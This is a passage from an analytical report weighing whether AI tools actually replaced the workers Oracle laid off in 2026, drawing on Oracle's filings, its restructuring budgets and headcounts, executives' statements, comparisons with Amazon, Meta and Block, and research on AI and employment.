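Most of that rise may have had nothing to do with Oracle. Hopes for an end to the war with Iran gave US stocks their best day since the previous spring, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/31/2026* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 2.9% and the Nasdaq composite, which contains many technology companies, rose 3.8%. Oracle beat the Nasdaq by about two percentage points, but a stock that usually moves one and a half times as much as the Nasdaq would have gained 5.7% that day without any news of its own. MarketBeat also listed new government business among the week's good news for Oracle.

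Even if the layoffs caused all of the extra rise, it was not especially large. Oracle was worth about $400 billion, so beating the two indexes by two or three percentage points added $8 billion to $12 billion to its value. The March cuts would save perhaps $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion a year after tax. Four to nine years of those savings would be enough to explain the whole gain, without any increase in confidence in Oracle's finances. But investors had been expecting layoffs since Ford's report of March 5, so the share price may already have reflected part of the benefit.

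Investors were no more enthusiastic on other days. On April 1, when the figure of 30,000 was spreading, the shares were down 0.7% in early trading (Rakhrai, *Oracle stock slips despite layoff reports*, 2026). The S&P 500 ended that day up 0.7% and the Nasdaq up 1.2% (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 4/1/2026*, 2026). The shares also fell in premarket trading in early February, when Stocktwits reported TD Cowen's suggestion of large job cuts. But Oracle had just announced its plan to raise up to $50 billion, partly by selling shares, which could easily explain that fall.

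Credit ratings reflect lenders' views more directly than share prices do, and Oracle's rating fell after the layoffs. On July 9, S&P Global Ratings lowered it from BBB to BBB-, one step above speculative or "junk" grade, according to SmarterArticles. S&P said the AI expansion would take more investment than it had expected. Without the job cuts, S&P might have lowered the rating sooner or further, but the savings were too small to offset its concern about Oracle's spending.

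## Whether AI did the work of those who left

AI probably did some of the work of the people who left Oracle, but the company has not disclosed how much. It linked AI to smaller teams in March 2026 and to job cuts in its June annual report. The pattern of the cuts fits an effort to save money and concentrate on the cloud business at least as well as it fits a shift of work to AI.

### Four explanations for the same layoff

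Suppose the bakery lays off its cake decorator. An icing machine may already do the job (substitution), the bakery may need the decorator's wages to pay for a new oven (reallocation), or it may have ordered an icing machine that has not arrived yet (anticipation). Or cakes may be selling badly, and the owner cites the icing machine because that sounds better to the bank. Critics call it "AI washing" when a company presents an ordinary reorganization as an AI story.

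Each explanation leads to different expectations about the jobs, the work and later hiring.

| Explanation | Jobs cut | Work afterward | Later hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Those whose tasks AI already does well | Continues with fewer people | Few replacements |
| Anticipation | Those the company expects AI to take over | Slows or falls to busy colleagues until the tools improve | Replacements if the tools disappoint |
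| Reallocation | Expensive jobs outside the favored business | Partly slows or stops | Hiring in the favored business |
| Reorganization | Overlapping teams and weak products | Ends or moves to another team | Hiring for new priorities, perhaps in cheaper countries |

A layoff can have several of these causes at once. Oracle might have cut jobs to free up money for data centers (reallocation) and chosen the jobs that AI made easiest to do without (substitution).

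AI usually substitutes for workers by helping the remaining employees get more done, so the company needs fewer of them. It rarely takes over one person's whole job. Oracle's research and development staff fell from 50,000 to 43,000 in fiscal 2026. To do the same amount of work, each remaining employee would have to produce about 16% more. A gain of that size is believable, because by early 2026 AI coding tools could complete many programming tasks with little help. It would be hard to see from outside, because no particular employee would have an AI replacement.

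### The AI sentence in the annual report

The best-known evidence that AI replaced workers is one sentence in Oracle's June 2026 annual report. Oracle wrote that adopting and deploying AI across its operations "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce." The sentence appears in the risk factors section, under a heading about how restructurings can be disruptive.

US securities rules require listed companies to describe the main risks of investing in them. Companies often disclose more than they have to, because investors who lose money find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed. A risk factor is therefore a warning about what could hurt the business, not an account of how much each cause contributed to a past event.

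Oracle's use of the past tense is good evidence that AI had already led to some job cuts. A company can mislead investors by writing that something "may" happen when it already has, and US courts have let shareholders sue over such wording. Oracle's lawyers would have had little reason to write "have resulted" if AI had not led to any cuts. The sentence does not show how many there were, since it would be equally true of 200 or 20,000.

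Just before that sentence, Oracle lists other reasons for adjusting its workforce, including management changes and acquisitions. It then introduces AI with the words "in addition" and does not rank the reasons.

Several news outlets nevertheless connected AI to the whole net reduction of 21,000. The Next Web wrote in a headline that Oracle "explicitly blames AI," and called the filing the most candid admission yet that AI was replacing jobs "at scale." *Oracle sheds 21,000 jobs in a year as AI rewrites the payroll* (Ingham, 2026) also presented Oracle as blaming AI for the whole reduction. But Oracle's sentence about AI does not give a number of jobs, and the 21,000 includes people who resigned and whom Oracle did not replace.

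Other reports were more careful. GDN Online (2026) described the restructuring as "partly driven" by AI and listed the other causes. *Oracle says AI strategy partly responsible for 21,000 redundancies* (Hale, 2026) was similarly qualified. "Partly" is fair as long as readers don't assume that AI was half the cause.

The sentence was also new. Before the fiscal 2026 plan, Oracle had published nearly the same passage, with the same list of causes but no mention of AI. It had also warned of "temporarily reduced productivity while employees adjust," but in the 2026 version it no longer calls the reduced productivity temporary. This may be only an edit, but Oracle would have had little reason to broaden the warning if AI had smoothly taken over the work.

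### How Oracle described its restructuring plan

A less noticed passage connects AI to the layoffs more directly. In a note to its financial statements, Oracle describes the 2026 restructuring plan as a way to take strategic measures and improve efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions." The note ties AI to the plan that paid for the layoffs, whereas the risk factor could refer to jobs that disappeared outside the plan, such as vacancies Oracle left open.

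When Oracle adopted the same plan in the summer of 2025, it described the purpose differently. It said then that the plan was meant to improve efficiency "due to our acquisitions and certain other operational activities," as it had said of its 2024 plan.

Oracle had also set the plan's original budget of $1.6 billion by then, about three quarters of what it expected the plan to cost by June 2026. So it had decided on a large restructuring before publicly connecting it to AI. This does not prove that AI mattered only for the later cuts. Oracle could have changed its mind about how to spend the original budget, or been using AI in the summer of 2025 without mentioning it.

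Elsewhere in the annual report, Oracle says that most of the plan's initiatives served its "continued emphasis" on developing, selling and delivering cloud products, which is the closest it comes to giving a main reason. This supports reorganization as an explanation, and to some extent reallocation. But the wording is vague enough to fit almost any recent Oracle restructuring, and a cloud business can also use AI to do more with fewer people.

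### What executives said about coding tools

On March 10, three weeks before the layoff emails, Oracle said AI coding tools had let it reorganize product development into smaller groups. According to Value the Markets, the company said the restructuring would reduce costs and let it offer more software for particular industries. Oracle was claiming that AI could replace some developers' work, since it expected to produce more with fewer developers. It made this claim before the layoffs, so the claim was not an excuse invented after bad publicity. However, the executives already knew about press reports of coming cuts, and probably about the plans themselves.

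The executives had another reason to talk about AI on that day's call with investors. Some investors feared that new companies would use AI to write cheap competitors to established business software, a prospect they called the "SaaSpocalypse." CRN reports that Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, rejected that theory but agreed that AI coding tools "would be a threat if we weren't adopting them." Larry Ellison said the tools were part of the reason Oracle considered itself a disruptor. To reassure investors, the executives had to show that Oracle was adopting AI quickly, and smaller engineering teams were a good example.

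Oracle also sells AI products, which gives it a second incentive to describe its own use of AI as a success. The two incentives make the executives' statements weak evidence of how many jobs AI replaced, though they do not make the statements false. The executives did not claim to know how many jobs AI replaced.

Oracle's figures do not show whether AI did the work of those who left, either. CRN reports that Oracle had delivered more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, in its applications for offices and particular industries. That count excludes the agents Oracle uses internally, which could replace its own employees. More than 2,000 customers had started using new Oracle applications during the quarter. Testing the claim about smaller teams would require knowing how much software Oracle produced per developer before and after it adopted the tools,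 which Oracle does not publish.

Ford's unnamed sources said some of the cuts would target jobs that Oracle expected to need less because of AI. The word "expected" suggests that AI influenced which jobs Oracle cut, but that it had not yet taken over the work.

### The story of the 47 database administrators

In the most specific account of AI replacing Oracle workers, The Next Web reports that automated systems took over the workload of 47 database administrators in Austin, with three senior architects supervising. It credits the story to *Time* and adds that it could not verify the example from Oracle's disclosures. It gives no source for its broader claim that Oracle has described replacing entire database teams with AI agents.

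The account is plausible. Database administrators install updates, make backups, control access and find out why databases run slowly. Much of this work is repetitive and leaves detailed records, which makes it easier to automate than most office work. Since 2018, years before the current AI agents, Oracle has also sold a database that does part of this work itself. If the account is true, some of the jobs may have gone to older automation that Oracle now groups with AI.

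Three architects might handle the difficult cases, or Oracle might have passed them to another team or to contractors. If Oracle passed them on, the agents replaced fewer than 44 people.

Even on the most generous reading, 44 jobs are about 0.2% of the net reduction of 21,000. If someone confirmed the story, it could show what AI can do at Oracle, but not how often Oracle used AI that way.

### Which jobs Oracle cut

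Judging by Oracle's headcounts, the cuts to developers were roughly in proportion to their share of the workforce. Research and development had 31% of Oracle's employees in May 2025 and accounted for 33% of the net reduction over the following year, though the second figure is approximate because of rounding. If coding tools were the main cause of the cuts, developers should have borne more than their share.

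Oracle divides its restructuring budget among its businesses, which offers another way to examine whether AI did the work of those who left. The table compares the summer 2025 budget with the one in the June 2026 annual report.

| Part of the budget | Summer 2025 | June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software | $484 million | $786 million | $302 million |
| Services | $326 million | $399 million | $73 million |
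| Hardware | $67 million | $83 million | $16 million |
| Other | $737 million | $835 million | $98 million |
| Total | $1,614 million | $2,103 million | $489 million |

As CRN explains, the "other" category is mostly severance for employees outside Oracle's three operating businesses. It should include developers, because Oracle does not assign research and development to any of those businesses. But "other" received only 20% of the increase, while cloud and software, which includes most of the sales staff, received 62%. Oracle increased the budget in the same week that it praised its coding tools, but it set aside most of the extra money for employees who do not develop its products.

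AI can also do some of the work of sales and support staff, so this counts against coding tools as the main cause of the layoffs, but not against the broader idea that AI replaced workers. Severance costs more in some countries than in others, and the budget does not show how many people Oracle meant to lay off in each part.

The cuts were deepest where employees cost the most. Sales and marketing had the highest cost per employee and shrank by 19%. Research and development ranked second on both measures, while services and administration cost the least per employee and shrank by about 8% each. One would expect this from a company trying to save money, but the figures are rough and four lines of business are too few to establish a pattern.

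Administrative staff in finance, personnel and legal support read many documents and answer routine requests. If Oracle had cut jobs wherever AI could do the most work, one might expect these departments to shrink faster than average. But if Oracle had already automated much of this work, partly with its own software, it would have had fewer jobs left to cut there.

### Whether the work still got done

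Oracle's revenue grew while its workforce shrank, as would be expected if AI did the work of those who left. The services business is the best example, because customers pay directly for the work consultants do. According to Oracle, services revenue rose 10% in fiscal 2026, while expenses fell 1% and headcount fell 8%. The margin, the share of revenue left after these expenses, rose from 19% to 27%.

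Outside contractors can explain only a little of this. The net reduction was 3,000 employees, and Oracle spent $37 million more on contractors. That would pay for about 310 people at the average cost of a services employee, or fewer than 1,000 at a third of that cost.

But the improvement has other possible explanations. Lower losses on unpaid bills accounted for $53 million of it, without which the margin would have been about 26%. Oracle may also have charged higher prices, dropped unprofitable projects or kept its consultants busier. The people laid off on March 31 had worked for most of the fiscal year and helped earn its revenue, so the year's revenue does not show that Oracle could manage without them.

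Oracle's total revenue rose 17% while it spent 3% less on selling its cloud products and software. It may have needed fewer salespeople because its customers changed, even if AI did none of the sales work. Cloud infrastructure provided 84% of the growth in cloud revenue, after adjusting for exchange rates. A few AI companies signed very large contracts for that infrastructure, and selling a contract worth billions doesn't take thousands of salespeople.

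Oracle spent $132 million more on computer equipment for research and development during the year, and it does not explain the increase. Some of the money may have paid for the computing power behind AI coding tools, but it could just as well have paid for servers to test new products.

There is little sign that Oracle's work suffered, but the cuts were recent, and neglected software may run well for a year before customers notice missing updates or slower repairs. Oracle warns that it can lose institutional knowledge in restructurings and that hiring freezes can leave the remaining employees with extra responsibilities. Some of the work may therefore have gone to these employees rather than to AI.

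### Hiring while cutting

Hale reported in September that Oracle was still hiring for AI and data center jobs during its next round of layoffs. That fits reallocation well, since the company was moving money to the business it favored. It is also compatible with substitution, because a company can replace some workers with AI while hiring people for other jobs.

Hiring people for the same jobs that Oracle said it no longer needed would be evidence against the idea that AI took over the work. There are no clear reports of such hiring so far, but Oracle does not publish its vacancies by type of job, and it can refill a job under a new title or in another country. Oracle says it hires in countries where technical expertise costs less. The US share of its workforce fell only from about 36% to 35% in fiscal 2026, so any shift abroad was small compared with the cuts.

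Oracle also says that people with expertise in AI computing have become increasingly hard to recruit, and that it may fail to retrain current employees in the skills that AI tools require. This suggests another way people could lose their jobs because of AI, without AI doing their work. As AI changes the skills Oracle wants, the company may lay off someone who knows an old product well but lacks the skills for a new one, and hire somebody else.

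Ford reported in March that Oracle had frozen or slowed hiring in its cloud business, which is harder to explain by AI replacing workers. A shortage of cash explains a pause in Oracle's fastest-growing business more easily than AI suddenly taking over much of the work does. By September, Oracle had raised far more money and was hiring for data centers, which is at least consistent with a cash shortage having caused the pause.

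### Amazon, Meta and Block

Oracle was one of many technology companies cutting staff. By late June 2026, 196 of them had laid off more than 119,800 people that year, according to the tracking site Layoffs.fyi (cited in Asianet Newsable, 2026). Such counts don't separate jobs that AI replaced from jobs cut for other reasons.

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. It then planned about $200 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, up from about $131 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told employees in June 2025 that AI would probably shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. But after the October cuts, he attributed them to culture, in particular the layers of management Amazon had added as it grew, and said they were not really about money or, for the time being, AI.

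Meta gave a reason closer to shifting money from staff to other spending. In spring 2026 it announced it would cut about 10% of its staff (roughly 8,000 people) and told employees this would help offset its other investments. It planned well over $100 billion in capital expenditure that year, up from about $72 billion in 2025.

In February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI tools and smaller teams. Unlike Oracle, Block was not building giant data centers, so it did not need to cut salaries to pay for them. But its workforce had more than doubled since 2019, so overhiring could also explain the cuts.

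These three companies all made large cuts within about seven months and had access to similar AI tools, but each explained its cuts differently. Their reasons probably did differ to some extent, but the explanations may also reflect what each company wanted employees and investors to believe. Oracle told investors about AI coding tools, while its email to laid-off employees mentioned only business needs and a broader reorganization.

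Oracle also had less cash to spare than Amazon or Meta. Both generated more cash than they spent on capital expenditure in 2025, while Oracle's free cash flow was deeply negative. If Meta wanted to offset its AI investments with job cuts, Oracle had a stronger reason to do the same.

### Research on AI and layoffs

Executives report many more job cuts in anticipation of AI than because of what it already does. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance*, surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025. In the survey, 21% said their organizations had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and another 39% said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said they had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use.

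The executives were describing their own companies' decisions, and some may have said they cut jobs in anticipation of AI because that sounds more forward-looking than saving money. But the same bias would also have encouraged them to report successful AI projects, and very few linked such projects to large cuts. The survey makes it a serious possibility that Oracle cut jobs in anticipation of AI, and Ford's report on the company supports this.

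*Firm Data on AI* (Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey, covering almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years.

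Oracle's workforce shrank by 13% in a single year, so if AI caused most of that, Oracle was a very unusual company. It may well be, because programming is one of the things AI does best and a software company has more programmers than most firms. The average effect across shops, factories and hospitals can be small even when the effect at a few companies is large. Still, the small average is a reason to want strong evidence before attributing most of Oracle's cuts to AI.

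Payroll records are more reliable than executives' opinions. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment in occupations that AI affects more and less. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most affected occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to the least affected. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up much better.

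Their method is useful for a case like Oracle's because it adjusts for shocks that hit a whole company at once. If an employer cuts every department to pay for data centers, those cuts alone would not show up as an effect of AI. The result is some of the best evidence that AI has reduced demand for certain workers, but it can't rule out every other cause, such as technology companies hiring fewer graduates after a period of very fast growth.

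The age pattern in the payroll study does not match what is known about the people Oracle laid off. Most respondents to the survey of former employees were over 40, though the sample may not be representative. The reported withdrawal of job offers to graduates in India fits the study better. If AI affected Oracle's employment in the way the study describes, much of the effect might be on people Oracle never hired, whom layoff counts would not include.

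The reasons employers give for layoffs are a poor guide to AI's role in them. US employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or roughly 5%, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers may cite AI too often to look modern, or avoid citing it for fear of a public backlash.

In March 2025, New York State added a question about automation to its official layoff notices to try to get more reliable answers. Almost a year later, Bloomberg reported that no company had answered yes, although Amazon was among those that had filed notices. Companies may have answered honestly, since a form about one layoff may not capture AI's gradual effects. But employers seem more willing to mention AI to investors than to a labor department that might ask further questions.

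### How much of the reduction AI explains

There is a good case that AI did a substantial share of the work. Oracle wrote in a legal document that AI had already reduced its workforce, and it included AI in the official description of its restructuring plan. It announced smaller engineering groups before the layoffs, when coding tools were improving quickly. According to The Next Web, revenue in the quarter of the March emails was 21% higher than a year earlier, and companies that grow that fast usually hire. The remaining 141,000 people would have had to produce only about 15% more on average to do the work of 162,000. AI could have provided much of that increase without doing all of anyone's job.

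Several facts count against the claim that AI did the work of those who left. Oracle had set up a large restructuring before it mentioned AI as a reason. Developers did not lose a disproportionate number of jobs, and most of the later increase in the restructuring budget was for other employees. Most of Oracle's growth came from renting out chips, which takes a lot of money and relatively few people, so rising revenue is weak evidence that AI replaced anyone in sales or software. Oracle also urgently needed cash and had good reasons to advertise its use of AI. No one has published figures for any Oracle team that show AI taking over a measured amount of work.

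For the cuts as a whole, the case that AI did not do the work of those who left is somewhat stronger, though not for every team. Oracle would probably have made most of the cuts even with much weaker AI tools, because it wanted lower costs and was moving toward cloud computing anyway. AI probably made some of the cuts larger and helped determine which jobs went, especially in programming, support and database work. In the March round, Oracle may have relied as much on what it expected AI to do soon as on what AI was already doing.
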